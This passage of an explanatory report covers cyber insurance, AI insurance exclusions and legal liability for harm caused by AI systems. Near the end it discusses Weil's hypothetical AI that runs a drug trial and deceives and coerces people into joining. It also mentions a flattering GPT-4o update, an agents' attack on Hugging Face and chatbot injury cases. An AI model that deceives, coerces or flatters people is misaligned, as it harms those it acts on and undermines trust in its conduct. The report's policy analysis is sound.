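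The available evidence suggests that insurance improves basic security. Currat and colleagues cite a review of studies that found a positive effect on customers' defences. They also think better defences are the main reason the number of claims has stabilised or fallen in parts of the largest markets. Some of the apparent benefit may come from selection, though, because insurers prefer firms that are already well defended.

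In interviews for the study, people in the industry suggested that firms gain little from improving their security beyond the minimum that insurers require. If so, the firm in the example would be better off financially not buying the $40,000 measure unless its insurer required it.

Critics also worry that insured victims pay ransoms more readily, since the money isn't theirs. Coalition, an American insurer, reports that a record 86% of affected businesses refused to pay. The 14% that paid is below the 20% to 30% that most other sources give for ransomware victims. This is only weak evidence that insurance doesn't encourage payment, because Coalition's customers may differ from other victims. Coalition would also have to fund many of the ransoms, so it has good reason to help its customers avoid paying.

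### When a risk can be insured

An insurer can cover a risk at a reasonable price if it can estimate how often losses happen, if each loss has a maximum size, and if its customers' losses are mostly independent. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, even for heavy-tailed losses, by leaving the excess with the customer, but it is much harder to make customers' losses independent.

Suppose a pool insures 1,000 firms, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. The pool expects 20 losses a year, or $100 million in claims, with a standard deviation of

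$5 million × √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ $22 million.

If each firm pays $150,000, the pool collects $150 million and, ignoring expenses, has only about a 1% chance of running short. A larger pool is safer still. With 4,000 firms, expected claims would be four times as large, but the standard deviation would only double.

A flaw in widely used software might also hit half of the 1,000 firms at once, say with a 1% chance each year. This would be a correlated loss, in which a shared cause strikes many victims, so they can't cover one another. It would add only $25 million to the expected yearly claims, so an insurer that looked only at averages might raise the premium by about $25,000 per firm. But if it happened, the pool would owe $2.5 billion at once. The standard deviation of yearly claims would rise from $22 million to about $250 million, and a larger pool would no longer help, because the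 same flaw would cost $10 billion among 4,000 firms.

To be sure of paying every claim, the pool needs access to roughly $2.5 billion. If investors want to earn six percentage points more than they would on a safe investment for putting that money at risk, the pool must pay them an extra $150 million a year. The firms would then have to pay $275 million a year, or $275,000 each, to cover expected claims of $125 million. Many would rather go uninsured. The insurer could instead offer a cheaper policy that excludes the shared event, but each firm would then be uninsured for an event in which its suppliers and customers might also be in trouble.

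Insurers can share large losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. From 2022 to 2024 they passed about half to three quarters of their cyber premiums to reinsurers. However, Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025. If one event hit many insurers, much of the loss would therefore fall on the same few companies.

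### Merck and the war exclusions

NotPetya, the destructive malware that crippled Maersk in 2017, also infected about 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under property policies that covered all risks not specifically excluded. Its insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, because intelligence agencies had attributed the malware to Russia.

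Merck settled with many of its 26 insurers, but eight were still disputing roughly $699 million when a New Jersey appeals court ruled in May 2023. Sams (2023), in *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*, explains that the judges read exclusions narrowly and found that the war exclusion required some military action. A government's ill will wasn't enough, especially when the victim was a drug company infected through accounting software. According to McGuireWoods (2024), Merck reached an undisclosed settlement days before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

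Merck won, but the dispute lasted more than six years. A small firm could go bankrupt in that time. The clinics that couldn't bill insurers during the Change Healthcare outage needed cash within weeks, and a payment six years later would not have saved them.

Insurers had also sold much of this cover without meaning to. Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of the insured losses from NotPetya came through property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. The industry calls this silent cover. Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, later required every policy to state whether it covered cyber losses. From March 2023 it also required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including some outside any war. A company in Merck's position would probably have a weaker case under such a policy, though courts may not yet have tested the new wording.

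Investigators can take months to establish who was behind an attack, and the best evidence may be secret. During that time, neither the victim nor its bank can be sure that the insurer will pay. The exclusions also remove cover for some of the losses a firm most needs to insure. In Cyentia's study of very large events, state-linked groups accounted for more than half of the recorded losses.

### The CrowdStrike outage

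CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 caused a correlated loss without an attacker, so war exclusions did not apply. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the update cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that because companies had high deductibles and low limits. Waiting periods also reduce what insurers owe. A company that restores its machines within 12 hours may be unable to claim for lost income.

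These were early estimates from a model, not claims that insurers had paid. If they are roughly right, the outage threatened few insurers because their customers bore most of the cost. That is good evidence that limits and deductibles protect insurers from a moderate correlated loss, but it is less reassuring for a firm hoping to rely on insurance in a worse one.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which began on 31 August 2025, stopped production at its factories for about five weeks. JLR had been negotiating a cyber insurance policy through a broker but had not completed the deal, according to a Reuters report cited in Sellers's *Jaguar Land Rover failed to finish cyber insurance purchase*. In late September the British government backed a commercial loan with a guarantee that it expected to unlock up to £1.5 billion to support JLR's suppliers.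 The BBC believed that no company had previously received government help because of a cyberattack, according to Computer Weekly's *JLR tentatively restarts production, following £1.5bn government backing*.

A typical insurance policy would have covered only a small part of the damage, though many people blamed the rescue on the lack of one. Swiss Re's average limit for a large European company is about £70 million. TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework* puts the direct losses in the hundreds of millions of pounds and the cost to the British economy at up to £1.9 billion.

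Much of that wider cost fell on suppliers, whom a policy in JLR's name would not have paid. Chambers' *What can businesses learn from the Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack* describes dependent businesses laying off staff within a couple of weeks. Their own insurance might not have helped either, because the usual extension for lost income covers a firm whose supplier can't deliver, not a car seat maker whose main customer stops buying.

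The guarantee backed a loan that JLR still has to repay, so taxpayers lose money only if it fails to do so. Even so, the risk exceeded what the responsible agency, UK Export Finance, would normally accept. According to Global Trade Review's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits*, the agency's chief executive raised this with the business secretary before the announcement, and the agency needed explicit government approval to proceed. The government took on part of an insurer's role without first collecting premiums or setting security requirements.

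### A state backstop

Some people want governments to promise in advance to pay for the largest losses. Suppose a government agrees to cover the 1,000-firm pool's losses above $500 million in the shared event. It expects to pay 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, and charges the pool that amount. The pool now needs only $500 million in reserve, which costs it $30 million a year instead of $150 million. Each firm's premium falls from $275,000 to $155,000.

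The government can do this because it can borrow after the event instead of setting money aside. But taxpayers take on the risk of a $2 billion bill, and part of the saving comes from not paying them for it. The fee may also be wrong. If the true chance of the event were 3%, a fair fee would be $60 million, and the government could undercharge for decades before the event exposed the mistake.

In November 2025 a committee of British MPs urged the government to expand schemes such as Pool Re, a reinsurer that the insurance industry and the government set up in 1993 to cover terrorism (Wells, 2025, *MPs urge expansion of government reinsurance schemes as cyber threats rise*). Pool Re's cyber cover applies only when a terrorist cyberattack causes physical damage, and it doesn't cover lost revenue, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The American terrorism programme likewise covers a cyberattack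 only if the government certifies it as terrorism, so neither scheme would have covered the CrowdStrike outage.

The best argument for a planned scheme is that governments will probably rescue large employers anyway. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told TechRadar that a framework would be better than deciding each case separately. A government that sets the rules in advance can charge fees, exclude firms with poor security and decide how much of each loss insurers must bear first.

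The Treasury said a month before the MPs' report that it had no plans to extend the scheme to further cyber risks (Parallel Parliament, *Pool Re*, 2025). One contributor to an Insurance Times article argues that there is no gap to fill because insurers can readily buy cyber reinsurance. Swiss Re's figures partly support this view, since they show that insurers are offering more cover than firms want to buy. Currat and colleagues also think that weak demand explains more of the lack of cover than limited supply does. A backstop would do little for small businesses whose owners have never heard of cyber insurance.

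The other main objection is moral hazard. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, warned after the JLR guarantee that companies might decide not to buy insurance or invest in security, according to RUSI's *'Moral hazard' warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025). But this objection applies at least as strongly to improvised rescues, and a planned scheme could refuse to help companies that had not bought private insurance first.

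Private reinsurance is probably sufficient for ordinary losses and even for a single very large one. Nobody has yet tested whether reinsurers could pay if a flaw hit half of the companies their customers insure in the same week. A backstop limited to events of that kind would leave the existing market mostly alone, so it would not help if a single company had a large loss like JLR's.

### AI exclusions

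In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. Businesses commonly buy this insurance in case they injure other people or damage other people's property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives paraphrases of the exclusions by Verisk, the analytics company that owns ISO. The examples in the table are invented.

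| Form | Cover it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes | Example of an excluded claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
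| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | AI-written instructions for a heater cause a fire |

A shop with CG 40 48 on its policy would still be covered for the customer's injury, but a shop with CG 40 47 would not. Some insurers exclude more. Berkley, for example, has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

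Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain the ISO exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays a report that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers may not use that permission, however, and in July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. An Australian trade article, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, cites a broker who says they have begun to appear in policies. The best evidence will come from the policies that firms renew in 2026.

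Cyber policies have changed less. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* finds that many insurers still treat AI as an extension of familiar risks such as unauthorised access and fraud, and that some have expressly confirmed cover for AI-driven attacks. This makes sense for insurers because, if an AI agent encrypts the distributor's files, the insurer pays for the same investigators and lost income as after an attack by a person, and the same limits apply. Swiss Re adds that an AI model may count as a computer system under a typical policy, so the policy may also cover attacks on the model.

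Insurers have much less experience with harm caused by what an AI system produces. A chatbot could injure or defame someone, or give thousands of people the same bad advice, and insurers neither priced these risks into older liability policies nor mentioned them. Fenwick lists the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the chance of very widespread harm among insurers' reasons for withdrawing cover. Without an exclusion, insurers could end up paying for a risk they never meant to cover, as happened with NotPetya.

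A firm can therefore have several policies and still have no cover. The injured customer's claim falls outside a general liability policy with CG 40 47 and outside most cyber policies, which exclude bodily injury. Insurers are also moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by PYMNTS. A firm that is about to let a chatbot advise customers could describe three or four realistic accidents to its broker and ask which policy would pay for each, and how much.

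### New policies for AI

Munich Re and several start-ups, including Armilla and Corgi, now sell separate AI liability policies. According to PYMNTS, their limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and their premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. This resembles the early history of cyber insurance, when insurers excluded cyber risk from ordinary policies and then sold cover for it separately.

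Limits of this size would cover many ordinary disputes, such as a claim that a hiring tool discriminated against one group of applicants, but only a small part of the loss in a large product-safety case. Swiss Re says that AI-related cyber claims remain limited, so insurers have little experience, and the models change faster than claims accumulate. An insurer with two years of claims about one model may have learned little about its replacement.

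The greater difficulty may be that losses are not independent, because many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million policies to 400 firms whose assistants all run on one model. If a faulty update makes the model disclose confidential information, all 400 could claim, for up to $2 billion in total. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o also reached its users through one central update. An insurer can ask which model each customer uses and cap the total cover it sells for that model, but only if customers know the answer. A customer whose software supplier changes models without notice may not know.

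### Catastrophic losses and the nuclear precedent

For a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, there is no claims record at all. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with a simple model from insurance. The total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the random number of events so far and each *Z* is the random cost of one event. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the expected yearly loss is that rate times the average cost. The difficulty with AI is that analysts can't list all the events that might happen, so they can't say what the costs of an event might be.

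They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. Officials or company leaders would then combine the estimates, and the groups would repeat the exercise regularly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

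The aim is to produce usable estimates, whether or not anyone sells insurance based on them. Carpenter and colleagues argue from a mathematical model that this would be better than relying only on past events, and that it could reduce exaggerated fears by forcing people to spell out how a disaster would happen.

But an estimate of this kind is very hard to check. Suppose underwriters give a $40 billion disaster a 1-in-200 chance each year, which makes the expected loss $200 million a year. If the true chance were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $800 million. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 95% at 1 in 200 and 82% at 1 in 50, so underwriters could learn little from a quiet decade about which figure was right.

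The closest working precedent for insuring such a risk is nuclear power. Private insurers in the 1950s wouldn't fully cover a serious reactor accident, and power companies wouldn't build reactors without cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current rules, the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, operators across the country must contribute up to about $165 million for each of their reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses. Insurers paid about $70 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the second layer has never been used.

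Cristian Trout, a researcher who published two papers on this precedent in 2024, proposes that developers of the most capable AI models should have to insure themselves against catastrophic harm to others, up to a cap. For disasters too large for private insurers, he suggests the government provide compulsory cover and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. A developer that made its models safer would pay less, so the scheme could reduce the risk even if no fund could pay for the disaster. But the fees would depend on estimates that are very hard to check, and developers would have a strong incentive to dispute them.

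The nuclear scheme would also be difficult to copy. If there were only five leading developers, each would have to contribute more than $3 billion to match the $16 billion fund. Japan's power companies shut down all of the country's reactors within about 14 months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and a serious AI disaster might similarly lead governments to halt every developer's most profitable models. The levy would then be due just when the firms that were supposed to cover one another had all lost income.

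Critics see the cap as a subsidy because it relieves the industry of the largest losses. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and a $16 billion fund would have covered only a small part of it. A cap for AI developers would similarly leave victims or taxpayers with most of a very large loss. Without a cap, bankruptcy would in practice limit a developer's liability, which might leave victims with even less.

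## Compensating the people harmed

Insurance protects the firm that holds the policy. The firm's customers get money from the policy only if they have a claim against the firm, and that depends mostly on what they can prove.

Suppose a thief copies an American customer's debit card number, address and Social Security number from a shop's database. He spends $900 from her bank account. A year later, somebody uses the other details to borrow $5,000 in her name. She could seek redress in four ways.

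| Route | Who must prove what | Usual time | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reversal | The bank must prove that she authorised the payment | About two weeks for at least a provisional refund | The $900 |
| Breach notification | Nobody has to prove anything | Often 30 to 60 days after the firm finds the breach | A warning, sometimes with free credit monitoring |
| Private or class claim | She must prove poor security, harm and a link between them | Years | Anything from a few dollars to her documented losses |
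| Action by a regulator | The regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule | Months or years | Usually nothing, unless a settlement creates a fund |

She will probably have the $900 back within two weeks. The loan may take months to clear up, and she may never be paid for the time she spends on it.

### Reversing a payment

Under American debit card rules, a customer whose card number was stolen owes nothing if she reports the payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. If the thief took the card itself, she can lose up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of noticing, and up to $500 if she takes longer. In either case, if she doesn't report the theft within the 60 days, she can lose whatever the thief takes after that. A credit card holder can lose at most $50.

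The bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, but only if it provisionally returns the money. To refuse the refund, it has to show that the customer authorised the payment.

These rules work well because the bank's own records show how much she lost, and she doesn't need to know which shop leaked her card number. A claim for leaked data is harder to settle because her Social Security number has no agreed price, a criminal may wait years before using it, and by then several firms may have leaked it.

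The bank can also do more than the customer to prevent fraud, and bearing the loss gives it a reason to do so. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compared American banks with British ones, which could more easily dismiss a complaint by insisting that their cash machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could ignore complaints became careless. The two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that liability explains the difference in fraud.

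The protection does not apply if the thief tricks the customer into sending the money herself, because American rules generally treat that payment as authorised. In Britain, banks have had to refund most victims of such tricks since October 2024, up to £85,000 and normally within five business days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

### What Equifax's victims received

Equifax is one of the three main American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. In 2017 it failed to install a patch for a known flaw, and intruders exploited it about two months after the patch came out. They took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, mostly from people who had never chosen to do business with Equifax. The company noticed the breach in late July and told the public 40 days later, in September.

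The settlement page of the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, gives the main terms. Equifax agreed to pay up to $425 million to help the people affected, of whom there were 147 million:

$425 million / 147 million ≈ $2.90 each.

Most victims of the Equifax breach never filed a claim. People with receipts for losses could ask for up to $20,000. Those who could show no loss were initially offered a choice between at least four years of credit monitoring and $125 in cash, according to Military Consumer. But only $31 million was available for the cash option, according to techyes' *Ftc equifax settlement payout 125 dollars*. That would have paid $125 to 248,000 people, or about one victim in 590. Far more people applied, and the FTC soon warned that they would get "nowhere near" the full amount. The only payout figure available is $5 to $40 per person, from a consumer blog, Doctor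 of Credit's *(Update) The Famous Equifax Class Action Settlement Pays Out $5-$40 Per Person*.

The money was also slow to arrive. Equifax settled in July 2019, but objectors appealed, and the Supreme Court turned down the last appeal in November 2021, according to Honaker (2022). The settlement became final in January 2022. The administrator sent additional payments in November 2024, more than seven years after Equifax announced the breach. Victims can get free help with identity theft until January 2029, even if they never filed a claim. For someone who discovers a fraudulent loan in 2028, this help is probably worth more than the cash.

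### When exposure counts as harm

Equifax's victims might have done worse at trial. US federal courts can hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete harm, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to people who had only been exposed to a risk of harm.

In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion, another credit bureau, had flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It had put similar flags on the files of 8,184 other people, who joined his claim. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had errors in files that no lender had read, which the majority compared to an insulting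 letter left in a desk drawer. A risk of later harm that never materialises does not by itself support a claim for damages.

When a thief has stolen personal data, lower courts have been more willing to hear claims if criminals have published or misused it. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), an appeals court allowed a claim by a former employee whose details a ransomware gang had posted online. If the thief is not known to have published or used the data, the result is harder to predict.

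State courts follow their own rules, and a legislature can set the amount of compensation in advance. When a firm's poor security lets a thief take certain unencrypted data, California lets each affected resident claim at least $100 without proving any loss. If a rule like that had covered all 147 million of Equifax's victims, Equifax would have owed at least $14.7 billion, more than four times its 2017 revenue. A fixed sum for every leaked record could bankrupt the firm that owes it, whereas a fixed sum works for cardholders because it is tied to a real loss of limited size.

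European law recognises more kinds of harm than American law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can claim for distress as well as financial loss. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a theft from Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. It held that fear of future misuse can be enough if the claimant shows that the fear is real and well founded, and that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. The sums are small, however. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's federal court suggested around €100 for losing control of one's data. A European victim therefore has a better chance than an American one of having a claim heard, but may not find it worth the trouble unless an organisation sues on behalf of all the victims.

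### Whether payment makes firms more careful

A payment can deter careless firms without compensating the people harmed, and the reverse is also true. Equifax paid $275 million in penalties to states and a federal agency on top of the fund for victims. The penalties may have encouraged other firms to patch faster, but they did not repair anyone's credit record. A refund from an insurer fully compensates the customer but may cost the careless firm too little to deter it.

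The best-known evidence on notification laws comes from *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Because American states passed these laws in different years, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could estimate their effect, and found that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. This modest benefit doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer breaches. Customers who are warned can freeze their credit, so identity theft could fall even if firms were no more careful.

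Evidence about fines and lawsuits is weaker. The GDPR raised the maximum fine and required firms to report breaches at the same time, so recorded breaches would have increased even if the fines were working. Lawsuits seem to depend more on visible financial harm than on bad security. Romanosky, Acquisti and David Hoffman found in 2014 that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when victims had lost money, and about six times lower when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. A firm could reasonably conclude that it should spend money on credit monitoring rather than on better security.

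Equifax's *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* claims that the company completely overhauled its security after the attack. The settlement required it to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years, so it had little choice. Such a court order will probably improve security more than the threat of a fine would, but only at a firm that has already been breached.

### Proving that an AI system caused an injury

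Suppose a man with diabetes asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much insulin to take. It recommends a dangerous dose, and he ends up in hospital. The pharmacy is the deployer, the firm that put the system to use. A software company built the chatbot on a model from a large developer.

In an ordinary American negligence claim, he has to show that one of these firms failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that failure to take reasonable care is hard to show, because the plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law "don't release the model" does not count as one.

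The link to the injury may be even harder to prove. The chatbot might answer the same question correctly the next day, or the developer might have since replaced the model. Each company can blame the other two, and all three can argue that the patient ignored the label on the box. In its proposed *EU AI Liability Directive*, which it has since withdrawn, the European Commission warned that opacity, complexity and autonomous behaviour could make proof of this kind "excessively difficult, if not impossible".

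Statistical evidence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose experts agree that a test the developer skipped would have prevented 40% of such errors. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, so 100 injured patients would all lose, although the test would have spared about 40 of them. If the figure were 60%, all 100 could win. A developer could owe nothing after skipping a test that would have prevented many injuries, or owe damages for injuries the test would not have prevented.

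### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes the need to prove carelessness. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, counts as a product.

The patient would benefit most from the rules on evidence. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose what it knows, and if the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if he has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that the patient has to argue that the difficulty is excessive but doesn't have to prove it. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

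Some of these rules apply to known weaknesses. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was a missing security update that it could have supplied. Its liability is also not reduced because a hacker exploited the flaw. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer would struggle to use that defence for prompt injection, which researchers have written about for years. It could still argue that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, given its warnings.

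Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI after the agents' attack. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives bad career advice from a language model as an example of something the directive doesn't cover. Free software supplied outside any business is exempt, which may include some models with published weights.

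The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither the new rules nor the old ones covered products first sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December". Several law firms, including Eversheds Sutherland in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), still give the uncorrected wording.

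Member states have to put the directive into national law by the same date, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds Lithuania, whose parliament passed its act in June. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), which brings the total to at least four of 27. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so he would have to use the older national law.

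Even the countries that have acted differ somewhat. German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, so the patient could sue the pharmacy and seek documents from the model's developer. But those companies can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court won't presume a defect when they refuse.

The United Kingdom is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed counting software and AI as products there too on 8 October 2026, but it doesn't expect to report until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

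### American cases and statutes

Congress has passed no general law on liability for AI, so American courts are adapting older rules. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the company's app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and allowed her to argue that the app was a defectively designed product. The ruling helps later claimants avoid early dismissal. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

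In a similar case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argues that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use.

Claims against deployers can be much simpler when the harm is a definite sum and the customer has kept a record of the conversation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a discount after his flight. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 rules out a version of that defence. A company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but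 the claimant must still prove the rest of the claim.

California's SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, serve mainly as deterrents. Under each law, the state's attorney general enforces penalties against developers that break its safety and reporting rules. Neither law gives injured people a new right to sue.

### Defendants who cannot pay

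A claimant can prove their whole case and still get nothing if the defendant has no money. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. This also weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 2% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm. For $50 million a year it could halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose only $2 billion, so it would save only

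(2% − 1%) × $2 billion = $20 million a year.

A developer that cared only about its assets would not buy the precaution, even if the court awarded the full $20 billion.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, that most smaller start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors continued to back them. His figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. A year later, Reuters reported that it was more than $65 billion, so Anthropic could probably raise the money more easily now, although not all revenue is spare cash.

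Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in reserve, and thinks the race for customers affects them more. This seems plausible for losses of that size. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a disaster could cause larger losses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, in which Weil explains his views, considers an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, which is conservative by American regulators' standards, the losses would be $10 trillion, more than any company could pay.

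The problem also arises on a much smaller scale. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) discusses start-ups that sell legal advice written by AI. If one of these companies gave thousands of tenants the same bad answer, the tenants' losses could exceed everything it owns. The tenants would also need a lawyer to sue it, and many would have turned to AI because they couldn't afford one.

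One remedy is to make other companies pay what a bankrupt one can't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes proposals to spread the unpaid part of a catastrophic liability across the rest of the industry. The EU directive permits national compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. At a Bundestag hearing, reported in *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Germany's consumer federation suggested an industry fund if cases show a need for one, like the fund that protects customers of failed travel companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the usual objection to taxpayer funding, that the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits.

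### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes to charge developers for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happens. He would make them strictly liable for some harms, so that victims needn't prove carelessness, and require them to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. His most original idea is that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger, the court should award punitive damages for the larger danger, on top of compensation for the actual injury.

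His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its faults in such a limited way. Each patient would receive punitive damages of

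*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the catastrophic harm, expected at the time of the system's release, that no court could make the developer pay for. *C*ₚ is the patient's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. *E*ₚ measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

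Suppose the system had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so *N* is $1 billion. If a patient with a typical injury is awarded $500,000 of an expected $50 million in total compensation, she also receives 1% of *N*, or $10 million. A developer could reduce this charge by making the disaster less likely, but not by preventing only the kinds of small harm that get it sued.

The result depends heavily on how courts measure *C*ₜ. Weil defines it as the harm expected in advance, but he also suggests that estimating it mostly means adding up the harm that happened. These can be very different. If there was a 10% chance of $500 million in injuries, the expected harm was $50 million. If courts divided by that figure, the developer would pay ten times *N* in the one case in ten when the injuries occur, which averages out to *N*. If courts divided by the actual $500 million, the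 developer would pay only *N* in that case, so on average it would pay for only a tenth of the risk it created.

Weil acknowledges that American law would have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process. The patient's $10 million is 20 times her compensation, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of more than nine times compensation will be acceptable. Trout also expects courts' estimates of *N* to vary wildly. If one jury could put a risk at $100 million and another could put the same risk at $10 billion, a developer might gain more from hiring excellent lawyers than from funding safety research.

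Weil takes most seriously the objection that some catastrophes may come without a near miss. If developers don't expect small accidents first, they won't expect to pay. The charge also gives them a reason to prevent the small accidents that would have served as warnings. He relies on the *E* terms to limit this, since they reduce the reward for preventing minor harms that have little to do with the catastrophic risk, but someone has to estimate those terms correctly. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI concedes another gap. If one company releases a new model and its rivals respond by rushing out unsafe ones, the first company can't be held liable for the harm those models do.

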